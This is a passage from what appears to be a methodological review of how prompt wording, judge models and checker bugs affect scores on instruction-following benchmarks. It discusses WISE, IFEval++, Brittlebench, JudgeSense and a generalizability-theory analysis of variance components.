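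Rule-based checkers can also contain bugs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark with 36 constraints and 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined samples of replies that had narrowly failed, and the researchers checked every disagreement by hand. They found that the checker read the first marked answer in a reply when it should have read the last. If a model quoted the prompt's instructions before answering, the checker could score the quotation instead of the answer. The bug affected at least 7,581 scored results. Any prompt wording that models tend to quote would trigger it more often, and the resulting drop in score would look like a wording effect.

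### Judge models' sensitivity to their own prompts

Constraints that no program can check still need a judge model, but the wording of the judge's own prompt can change its verdicts.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 880 items and 25 judge models. Each judge saw an item under two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also saw each instruction a second time without any change. If $J_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items with the same verdict under both wordings and $J_{\text{rep}}$ is the share with the same verdict when the prompt is repeated, the effect of rewording is

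$$\Delta J = J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{rep}}.$$

For example, Claude Haiku gave the same verdict on 95.6% of factual statements when the wording changed and 100% when it didn't, a loss of 4.4 points. The table shows the average loss for each task. It leaves out judges whose verdicts matched less than 90% of the time on a task with the same wording, because their agreement had little room to fall.

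| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Agreement lost to rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 20 | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 |

Models from the same developer tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could be confident only that the losses for coherence and factual correctness exceeded two points, the smallest effect they considered important. The five-point scale also explains much of the coherence loss, which fell to 7.4 points when they merged the ratings into "high" and "low".

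None of the four tasks involves checking a constraint, although the yes-or-no question about facts has the same form. Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't have anyone independently confirm that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so some of the lost agreement could reflect a real difference in the question. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers found faults, including a template that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no".

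*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests models as judges of individual constraints. Human annotators labelled 653 constraints from 141 instructions as met, partly met or not met. Seven models then judged the same replies, some models both with and without reasoning. Reordering the constraints, changing their layout or rearranging the sections of the judge prompt changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of the models' labels. None of these edits changed the wording, so they don't show how much a paraphrase would matter. Correct labels became wrong about as often as wrong labels became correct, so an average score would usually change less than the individual labels.

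Accuracy was a bigger problem than stability. Annotators had marked 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting, and only three did better than that, none by more than one percentage point. The judges detected some failures, but most judges labelled partly met constraints as fully met more often than as partly met.

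Telling a judge to be strict can cause the opposite error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instructed a judge to be conservative when checking the format of 200 outputs. A manual audit found no genuine violations among the disputed failures, which all came from over-cautious judgements.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a larger effect of rewording, but in a small experiment. Two OpenAI models compared pairs of responses to ten questions, 20 times with each of two equivalent judge prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). In a larger test with an unchanged prompt, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so some of the majorities were probably narrow enough to change by chance.

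The choice of judge may matter more than its prompt. In Messing's analysis of 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them, but the other six models showed little difference between judges.

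A judge's scores can also be stable because the judge is too insensitive to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the criterion for judging replies to medical questions and left the replies unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, a judge like this would probably give steady scores across prompt variants while missing many real failures.

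In instruction-following tests, the judge is usually given the request along with the reply, as in MCJudgeBench. Rewording the request also changes the judge's prompt, so a difference in score could come from either the tested model or the judge. Giving the judge the same statement of the constraint for every wording would avoid this.

For requirements that a program can check, the simplest solution is to keep the program and fix its errors. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends code for word counts, JSON and exact phrases, and judge models only for qualities such as tone. *LIFT* (2026) divides its constraints the same way. Code checks whether a reply uses the word "cards" three to six times, and a judge decides whether a passage includes Python code that computes reaction rates. When a judge is needed, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and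 colleagues, 2026) treats a fully reworded judge prompt as a new measuring instrument, so a tester who rewrites the prompt has to check its reliability again.

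## Whether reworded instructions ask for the same thing: human judgements and validity checks

Even with a perfect checker, a difference between two prompts' scores counts as error only if the prompts ask for the same thing. But two prompts may ask for the same thing by one standard and not by another.

### Three standards of equivalence

The weakest standard for judging whether two prompts ask for the same thing is that the same checker applies to both. Testers can easily meet this standard because they choose the checker. For example, a program that tests for eight words can score replies to both "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Answer in eight words or so", even though a nine-word reply satisfies only the second instruction.

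A stricter standard is that people read the same requirement in both prompts. "Eight words or so" fails this standard because most readers would accept nine.

The strictest standard is that someone good at following instructions would find both prompts equally easy. "Answer using exactly as many words as a spider has legs" fails this standard as a rewording of "Answer using exactly eight words". The same checker works for both, and anyone who knows about spiders will agree that the answer needs eight words. But the reworded prompt also requires recalling a fact, so a six-word answer may come from confusing spiders with insects.

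This last standard is the hardest to apply because testers need evidence of ease that is separate from the models' scores, such as how well people follow each wording or how much effort it takes them. If testers judged ease by the scores, every wording that lowered a score would count as harder, and no wording effect could count as error.

### How people read the WISE sentences

Zhan and colleagues showed five annotators 24 instructions, made from six of the WISE sentences with targets of 5, 8, 10 and 12 words. The instructions appeared in random order, without labels for the type of wording. The annotators decided whether each instruction required exactly the stated number of words. They also rated its clarity, naturalness, ambiguity and complexity on five-point scales.

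Each sentence therefore received 20 judgements. "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" were each judged to set an exact count all 20 times. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" was judged to do so 19 times. Three sentences were judged to do so 18 times each: "Avoid using any number of words other than N", "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" and "Use no word count except N".

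Annotators rejected the exact reading in only seven of the 120 judgements. Each time, the same annotator had accepted that reading of the same sentence with the other three target numbers. Changing the number doesn't change whether the sentence can be read as exact, so most of the seven rejections were probably slips.

Every annotator read "no length other than N words" the same way as the plain instruction, yet average compliance was 12.2 points lower with it. Misreading is also too rare to explain the larger drops in compliance. If models misread "Use no word count except N" 10% of the time and always failed when they did, compliance would fall from 49.2% to about 44%. It actually fell to 18.7%.

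Five people are a small sample. If only 55% of English speakers took a sentence to mean an exact count, five randomly chosen speakers would still all read it that way about 5% of the time. A share that low is hard to believe for sentences this explicit, but the difference between 18 and 20 judgements is too small to rank the sentences.

The paper's overall measure of agreement also seems to be wrong. It gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. But seven rejections, distributed among the annotators as the paper reports, could produce a kappa of at most about 0.17. A low kappa would not be worrying here, because nearly every answer is "yes" and chance agreement is therefore already 89%. The error doesn't affect the two unanimous sentences.

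A more important limitation is that the question revealed the intended reading. Someone asked whether an instruction requires exactly eight words may agree, even if they wouldn't have read it that way on their own. Asking people to explain the instruction in their own words would be a stricter test.

The annotators also never had to follow the instructions, so the study doesn't show whether people would find them equally easy. The clarity and complexity ratings are the closest evidence, but the paper reports only how consistent they were, not the average for each sentence. The two wordings in the unanimous pair were about equally easy for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek Chat scored at most two points lower with "no length other than N words", whereas GPT-4o mini scored 27 points lower.

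The study leaves out the other WISE sentences, including "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and the affirmative sentence with the number at the end. Readers would probably interpret these correctly too, but that is an assumption.

### Checks by judge models and experts

Human judgement is practical for 24 instructions but expensive for thousands, so Dong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to screen the cousin prompts in IFEval++. They included the scoring functions' code in the model's prompt so that it could compare each instruction with what the code would test. They wanted to catch nearly every faulty prompt, even if that meant rejecting some good ones.

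To test the screening, the team told a language model to write 900 prompts with deliberate errors. GPT-5-mini caught 898 of them (99.7%). The team had refined GPT-5-mini's instructions on those same 900 prompts, but GPT-5-mini then caught 2,997 of 3,000 new ones (99.9%).

They also report 90.0% precision on IFEval's 541 original prompts, which seems to mean that GPT-5-mini accepted about 487 and flagged the other 54. Many of the flagged prompts were faulty or ambiguous, even though the original benchmark had been checked by hand, and the team corrected them before the main experiments. The true false-alarm rate was therefore below 10%.

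Screening that catches planted errors may still miss accidental ones. A model asked to plant an error might change 400 words to 500, which plainly contradicts the program. An accidental change could be subtler, such as "aim for 400 words" in place of "at least 400 words". The screening also checks for mismatches between prompt and program, so it could accept a correct prompt that is much harder to understand.

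Even a few missed faults matter for reliable@10, which requires a pass on every prompt in a family. If 1% of the cousin prompts were faulty enough to make a correct reply fail, an average score would fall by at most one point, but about 8.6% of the families would contain at least one such prompt.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how typing errors, stray characters, added text and paraphrases affect performance on question answering, mathematics and coding. It combines a judge model with human experts. A change is acceptable if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it.

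The judge model examined 100 examples of each type of change on each benchmark. Three experts also labelled 35 examples per benchmark for the four types most likely to damage the meaning: typing errors, merged words, split words and deleted stopwords (very common words such as "the"). Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it could have missed a change in meaning that it had introduced, although people also checked paraphrases.

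This criterion works better for questions with one correct answer than for instructions. If someone deletes the stopwords from "What is the capital of France?", the answer is still Paris. But many stopword lists include "not", and deleting it turns "Do not use commas" into an instruction to use commas.

A reworded prompt can also keep all its information but become harder to read. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the most harmful word-level change and only 0.4 under the most harmful paraphrase. People would also find a prompt full of typing errors harder to read than a clean paraphrase, so the word-level comparison fails the strictest standard even if no information is missing.

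### Prompts that leave the task unstated

Some apparent wording effects arise because a prompt doesn't explain the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that such underspecified prompts cause much of the observed sensitivity. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on each of three tasks: judging sentiment, sorting news articles by topic and answering MMLU questions. A minimal prompt might show a film review followed by "Sentiment:", while an instruction prompt asks for the sentiment and lists the permitted answers.

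Instruction prompts sometimes made a large difference. For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has no instruction tuning, they raised average MMLU accuracy from 43.6% to 57.0%, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6.

In other cases, instruction prompts made results worse. When LLaMA-3.2-3B judged sentiment, they lowered average accuracy from 82.6% to 77.6% and raised the standard deviation from 5.1 to 11.9 points. All three base models also did worse with instruction prompts on the news task.

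These figures come from log-likelihood scoring. Under minimal prompts, the permitted answers often had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, because the model assigned most of the probability to other text. The scoring rule selected the most probable of these very unlikely answers, so a small edit could easily change the result.

Two solved examples for each possible answer helped more consistently than instructions. Adding them to minimal prompts raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on sentiment from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the standard deviation from 4.0 points to 0.4. The examples show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take. Pecher and colleagues tested only LLaMA models on classification tasks, so the size of these gains may not carry over to other models or to longer replies.

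A reader could reasonably respond to a minimal prompt by continuing the review, so it isn't equivalent to an instruction prompt. An instruction-following benchmark would have the same problem if it used "Keep it short" as a variant of "Use fewer than 20 words", because a model's score would depend partly on how well it inferred the limit. But underspecification can't explain the WISE results for exact word counts, because every sentence states the number and the annotators almost always understood it as exact.

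### Added text that competes with the constraint

A prompt can also state a constraint clearly but add something else for the model to do. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied this with real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as data scientist. They made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same constraints (one to three) to both. IFEval's code scored the replies. The table gives prompt-level strict accuracy.

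| Model | Without a role (%) | With a role (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | −28.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3 | 53.2 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | −27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | −20.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | −24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −17.0 |

Every model did much worse with a role, and the ranking also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last without a role and fourth with one.

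One user wanted a framework and Python code for predicting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The reply had to be exactly eight sentences long and end with a set phrase. When the prompt included "as a data scientist", the reply included more specialised methods and a warning that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. A user who assigns a role probably wants this kind of detail, but it is hard to fit into eight sentences.

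Scores fell most on constraints that apply throughout the reply, such as keywords, forbidden words and length, and on fixed closing phrases. They fell less on titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues conclude that the expertise and explanatory style that a role encourages compete with the constraints. The effect hardly changed when they adjusted for reply length, so longer replies are not the main cause.

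The team extended each request into a conversation of up to five exchanges with a simulated user. They appear to have checked every reply, so some of the loss may come from later turns, after the two conversations had diverged.

The two versions of a request are not equivalent, because only one includes a role that requires expertise, even though they share a checker and "exactly eight sentences" means the same in both. The loss therefore shows how well a model handles competing demands. As with the distractors in IFEval++, testers shouldn't treat it as noise and average it out.

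### Whether coping with wording belongs to the construct

Researchers disagree about what a lower score on some prompts means, even when a tester has removed the vague prompts and those with extra demands, and people read all the remaining ones the same way.

On one view, failing a reworded instruction shows a real weakness in following instructions. Dong and colleagues point out that users phrase the same requirement in many ways, and argue that a reliable model should respond correctly to all of them. Someone who asks for eight words and gets one has a useless answer, whether the model misread the instruction or miscounted. Zhou and colleagues had a similar concern about models that learn only stock phrases.

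This view needs a limit, however, because the sentence about the spider's legs also asks for eight words, and a tester could invent far more obscure requests. A reasonable limit would be the range of phrasings people actually use, which WISE didn't measure.

The opposing view is that the test measures whether a model carries out a requirement it has understood, so trouble with the wording is noise. Romanou and colleagues lean this way when they try to separate a model's underlying ability from "superficial input noise". Pecher and colleagues likewise attribute much of the instability to unclear prompts, not to an inability to do the task. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. In most cases, the classifiers could find the right answer in the middle layers whether or not the prompt was clear, even when the model's output was wrong.

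That evidence fits classification, where a model can represent the right answer internally but fail to express it. It applies less well to an eight-word reply, where there is no single right answer and the model has to build the reply word by word.

The opposing view also assumes that the model understood the requirement, which a score alone can't confirm. A tester could have the model restate the instruction before answering. If it correctly restates "Use no word count except eight" as "exactly eight words" and then writes ten, it probably understood the requirement but failed to carry it out. If it succeeds after restating, the original wording was probably the obstacle. Restating could also help by giving the model an extra step to plan its answer, so a fair comparison would include the same step for the plain instruction.

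The appropriate view depends on what the score is for. In WISE, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.3% and 56.3% with the plain instruction. When the instruction was reworded as "no length other than N words", GPT-4.1 mini fell to 37.3% and Sonnet only to 54.3%.

GPT-4.1 mini's 20-point loss doesn't matter to a company that writes one fixed prompt for its software, because it can use the plain sentence. For that company, the two models are about equally good at this task. A company that runs a public chatbot can't choose its users' words. If some of them write the second sentence, they will notice the additional failures, so Sonnet is the better choice, by a margin that depends on how many users write that way.

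If a researcher instead wants to know whether models can plan the length of a reply, the variants should meet the strictest standard, because a sentence that is harder to understand would lower the score for a reason unrelated to planning. For the chatbot, it is enough that people read the same requirement in every variant. Removing the harder sentences from that test would hide failures that its users would experience.

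## How much of the score variance comes from the prompt

After choosing a set of equivalent wordings, a tester still needs to know how much the score varies among them. If it varies by half a point, one wording is enough, but if it varies by eight, a five-point gap between two models tested with different wordings means very little. Generalizability theory, the source of the idea that a result is a sum of separate effects, offers a way to estimate this variation from a small trial and then plan the full test.

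### From a pilot to a planned test

Generalizability theory divides measurement error among its sources, such as raters, test items or testing occasions, whereas older testing theory puts it all into a single term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains the theory in a study of human and AI graders on a Chinese language exam. When one model takes an instruction-following test, the sources are the items, the prompt wordings, the interaction between items and wordings, and run-to-run noise. The variance from each source is called its variance component.

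The first of two stages is a pilot, called a G study, in which the tester gives the model a modest number of items, each in every wording, and runs each prompt several times. The tester estimates the noise from how much scores vary between runs of the same prompt. The tester then estimates the wording effect from how much the wordings' average scores differ, after correcting for the noise and the interaction between items and wordings that remain in those averages.

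Suppose a pilot tests 50 items in five wordings, runs each prompt twice, and scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The noise component is 0.08 and the interaction component is 0.04. Even if no wording were better than another overall, the five wordings' average scores would have a variance of about 0.04/50 + 0.08/100, or 0.0016. If their actual variance is 0.0076, the wording component is the difference, 0.006, which is equivalent to a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points.

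In the second stage, a D study, the tester uses these components to project the error of a planned test. For $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of every combination,

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{NVR}.$$

The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the tester would get from all items and wordings of the same kind.

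Adding items shrinks every term except the prompt term, which isn't divided by $N$, so the variance can't fall below $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}/V$. With the pilot's figures, a test with one wording has a standard error of at least 7.7 points, however many items it has. Using five wordings lowers that minimum to 3.5 points. Adding runs helps least because $R$ divides only the noise term.

### The calculation for an exact word count

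Across the six main wordings in WISE, average compliance over eleven models was 49.5%, 39.0%, 40.8%, 28.9%, 46.9% and 50.1%. These scores have a mean of 42.5% and a standard deviation of about 8.1 points, so the prompt component of the variance is about 65 squared percentage points.

Suppose a tester makes 541 calls, one for each prompt in IFEval, and each reply has a 42.5% chance of passing. The items and noise together then contribute a variance of 42.5 × 57.5/541, or about 4.5. With one randomly chosen wording, the variance from wording is 65, so the standard error is the square root of 65 + 4.5, or 8.4 points. If the tester divides the same 541 calls among all six wordings, the variance from wording falls to about 11 and the standard error to 3.9 points. These figures ignore the interaction, which is small with so many items.

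| Number of wordings | Standard error with 541 calls (points) | Standard error with 5,410 calls (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Making ten times as many calls with one wording barely reduces the error, but adding a second wording without increasing the number of calls reduces it by more than two points.

A tester who used only one wording would see none of this. The usual formula would give a standard error of about 2.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly four points either side of the score. If the tester picked one of the six wordings at random, that interval would contain the six-wording average only about a third of the time. With 5,410 calls, the interval would be narrower and contain the average less than 5% of the time.

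The projection depends on treating the six wordings as a random sample, but Zhan and colleagues wrote them by hand, so the standard deviation of 8.1 points describes that set and not the wordings people use. Six wordings are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Even with a random sample and normally distributed scores, the data would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 5 to 20 points.

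The prompt component depends on both the model and the set of wordings, so a tester can't carry it over from one set to another. Across these six wordings, the standard deviation ranges from 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 19 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. But in the experiment with more "avoid" and "except" sentences, which also had six wordings, Opus's scores ranged from 24.0% to 80.7%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points.

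### Wording effects that cancel in a comparison

When two models are tested with the same prompt wording, the wording's shared effect on their scores cancels out in the comparison, so only the effects that differ between the models add error.

Zhan and colleagues' scores for eleven models under six wordings are enough for a rough estimate of the variance components, which they don't report. Analysis of variance compares how much average scores differ between models, how much they differ between wordings, and how much variation is left after subtracting both.

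| Source | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 313 | 17.7 | 73 |
| Wording effects shared by all models | 60 | 7.7 | 14 |
| Wording effects specific to one model, plus noise | 58 | 7.6 | 13 |

Each score in this calculation is an average of 300 replies, so little noise remains. This noise probably makes up no more than a third of the last component.

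Most of the variance comes from real differences between the models, whose average compliance ranges from about 16% to 80%. Comparisons between very strong and very weak models are therefore more reliable than comparisons between close ones. With a single shared wording, the model-specific effects of wording alone give the difference between two models a standard error of about 9 to 11 points. With all six wordings, this falls to about 4 points. The order of the five models that scored close together under the plain instruction is therefore weak evidence of their order under other wordings.

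*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks that use judge models. When some judges favour some systems (a system-by-judge effect), adding judges reduces the resulting error in a comparison, but adding items does not. The paper describes running more items as the field's reflexive response to noisy evaluations. In a benchmark checked by a program, the model-by-wording effect plays the same role as the system-by-judge effect, and only testing more wordings reduces the error it causes.

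### Brittlebench's division between items and prompts

Romanou and colleagues estimated the role of the prompt on a much larger scale. Brittlebench applies 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks, in four groups:

- **Changes to words:** typing errors, deleted stopwords, merged or split words, and extra spaces between words or around punctuation.
- **Padding:** quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
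- **Added text:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase alongside the question.
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

For each model and benchmark, the team recorded whether the model answered item $i$ correctly under change $j$, then divided the variance of these results into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i\big(\text{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{\text{item}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_i\big[\text{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{prompt}}.$$

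The item part measures how much the items differ in their average success rate. The prompt part measures how much the result for the same item changes between prompt versions. Suppose there are four items and ten prompt versions of each. The model gets two items right in all ten versions, a third item right in five, and the fourth right in none. The total variance is 0.234. Only the third item's result changes between versions, which contributes 0.0625, so the prompt share is 27%. The other 73% comes from differences in the items' average success rates.

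The prompt share in this division combines three components that generalizability theory separates: the average effect of a prompt change, the item-by-prompt interaction and run-to-run noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so an answer that would have changed on a second run of the same prompt counts as prompt sensitivity. They therefore describe their prompt share as an upper limit.

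The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Changes to words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
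| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, matches the 21.6 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained solved examples, it fell to 10.7%. The questions had four options, so a model that merely found them harder to read should still score about 25% by guessing. Many replies probably lacked an answer in the tags that the scoring program looked for, so part of this drop comes from the answer format.

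The coding results contain a clearer case. When the team split words in the prompt, models copied the broken words into their programs, including `i nt` for `int`, and the programs failed to run even though their logic was often intact. As with the JSON constraint in WISE, whether that counts as a failure depends on what the output is for.

The changes to words are also more severe than "typing errors" suggests. By default, each word and each character has a 50% chance of being selected for errors. People can usually still work out the question, but few users write like that.

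A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This counts even one swap between neighbours, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, equivalent to little more than one swap. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks reordered the models much more, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.67. Some swaps would also occur if the team repeated the original prompts, as they did in WISE, but the team ran each prompt only once, so it can't tell how many.

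The prompt accounted for about half of the total variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial models, whose total variance was smaller. The prompt share was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominated on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels on MMLU and GPQA, so robustness now separates them. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA, whose questions are very hard. A model that has to guess will answer differently after almost any change to the prompt, which would produce a large prompt share even on a benchmark that is far from solved.

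### Why paraphrases did so little harm

Of these changes, paraphrases most resemble the wording variants in instruction-following tests, and they had the mildest effects. Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points under the worst paraphrase type. Both Llama 3.1 models scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher with each of the three types of paraphrase than with the original questions.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may really cope well with paraphrases. Or paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to read than the originals, because the model standardises the language and because models may handle machine-written text better. If the second explanation is correct, paraphrases from another language model would underestimate how much human variation in wording affects scores. Distinguishing between them would require human paraphrases of the same questions.

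GPT-5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points under the three types of paraphrase. But its loss may have little to do with paraphrasing, because it also lost 3.7 points from extra spaces around punctuation, while no other model lost more than 1.1. With one run per prompt, it's hard to tell whether GPT-5 is sensitive to small edits in general or scored unusually high on the original questions.

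The mild results are consistent with IFEval++, where rephrasing the prompts changed average accuracy only slightly. But Brittlebench's variance shares can't be transferred to IFEval, because Brittlebench contains no instruction-following benchmark and none of its paraphrases changes a stated requirement on the form of the answer the way WISE does.

### Messing's total evaluation error

Messing applies generalizability theory to the whole process that turns a prompt into a published score. He calls the framework total evaluation error, after a similar approach in opinion polling that treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. His model has terms for items, prompt variants, judge or tested models, the randomness setting and repeated runs, and for interactions between pairs of these. The formula for $N$, $V$ and $R$ simplifies his projection by leaving out the terms for judges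 and randomness settings.

He treats items and prompt variants as samples from larger sets. He does not treat judges or randomness settings this way, because testers usually choose those deliberately. He also requires all variants to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method, which is his version of the assumption that the prompts are equivalent.

Prompts accounted for 2.7% of the score variance on MMLU in a projection for a design with 200 questions, four prompt variants, three models, three randomness settings and eight runs. Differences between questions accounted for about 80%. Questions that were harder for some models than for others added 10.5%, and overall differences between the models added 6.7%. With a version of the statistical model suited to pass-or-fail data, the prompt-related share rose to 6.1%.

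On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge mattered far more than the wording of the judges' instructions. Three judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance: overall differences between judges, their disagreements about particular replies, and their different reactions to the wording. The share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. He didn't vary the requests to the tested models, so the result doesn't show how much the wording of those requests matters. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

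Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each is projected to cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. Most of that money would go on repeated runs, which reduce run-to-run variance, already a tiny part of the variance in the average score.

Messing's experiment with Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of replies, shows how a large sample can mislead when it is scored with a single setup. Judge models scored 4,676 of these pairs under five prompts. Messing then drew samples of different sizes and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. At 100 pairs, the intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts about as often as they should. At 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time,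 because they had narrowed around the result of one setup. The same would happen with a single wording in WISE. In this experiment, the judge caused more of the error than the prompt.

### Why "half" and "2.7%" are compatible

On MMLU, Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues) associates over half of the variance with the prompt, while Messing associates 2.7% with it. These figures are shares of different totals, so they do not conflict. Brittlebench divides the variance of single responses, each of which is right or wrong. Messing divides the variance of an average over many responses, in which most of the interaction and nearly all the noise have cancelled out.

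An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A model gets about 86% of questions right and has the variance components below. The last column gives the projected values for an average over 200 items, four wordings and eight runs.

| Source | Variance component | Share of single-response variance (%) | Share of the variance of the mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.06000 | 50 | 92 |
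| Wording | 0.00002 | under 0.1 | 2 |
| Item-by-prompt interaction | 0.01000 | 8 | 4 |
| Run-to-run noise | 0.05000 | 42 | 2 |

For the same model, Brittlebench's method would attribute all the variance except the item component to the prompt, which comes to 50%. Messing's method would attribute the wording and interaction components to the prompt, which come to about 5% of the variance of the mean.

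The prompt share depends heavily on the amount of noise. If the model gave the same answer on every run, all of the 0.06 outside the item component would be interaction, and the prompt share of the variance of the mean would be about 21%. Romanou and colleagues used settings that keep noise low for at least some models, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies.

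The rest could come from the variants themselves. Brittlebench's variants include garbled words and rows of quotation marks. Messing used four versions that all specify the same answer format, and he excluded the one whose replies often broke off before the answer. The versions' average scores were within 1.4 points of one another. A wider set of prompts would have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

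Even for a fixed set of prompts, a share of variance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. If the invented test grew from 200 to 20,000 items, the prompt share of the variance of the mean would rise from about 5% to 62%, even though wording would have no more influence than before. The share would rise because the item term would shrink by a factor of 100, and the standard error would fall from 1.8 points to 0.3. A standard deviation in percentage points avoids this confusion. It was about 8 points for the wordings in WISE and less than 1 point for Messing's four versions of MMLU.

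A variance share also needs a baseline. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which covers questionnaires about what AI models prefer, argues that a variance share means nothing until readers know what the same calculation gives on data with no such effect. It estimates that baseline with simulated data. For Brittlebench, an equivalent baseline would come from running every unchanged prompt as many times as there are variants and calculating the "prompt" share of those results. Only the excess over that baseline would be evidence of sensitivity to the prompt.

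### Fixed sets and wider populations

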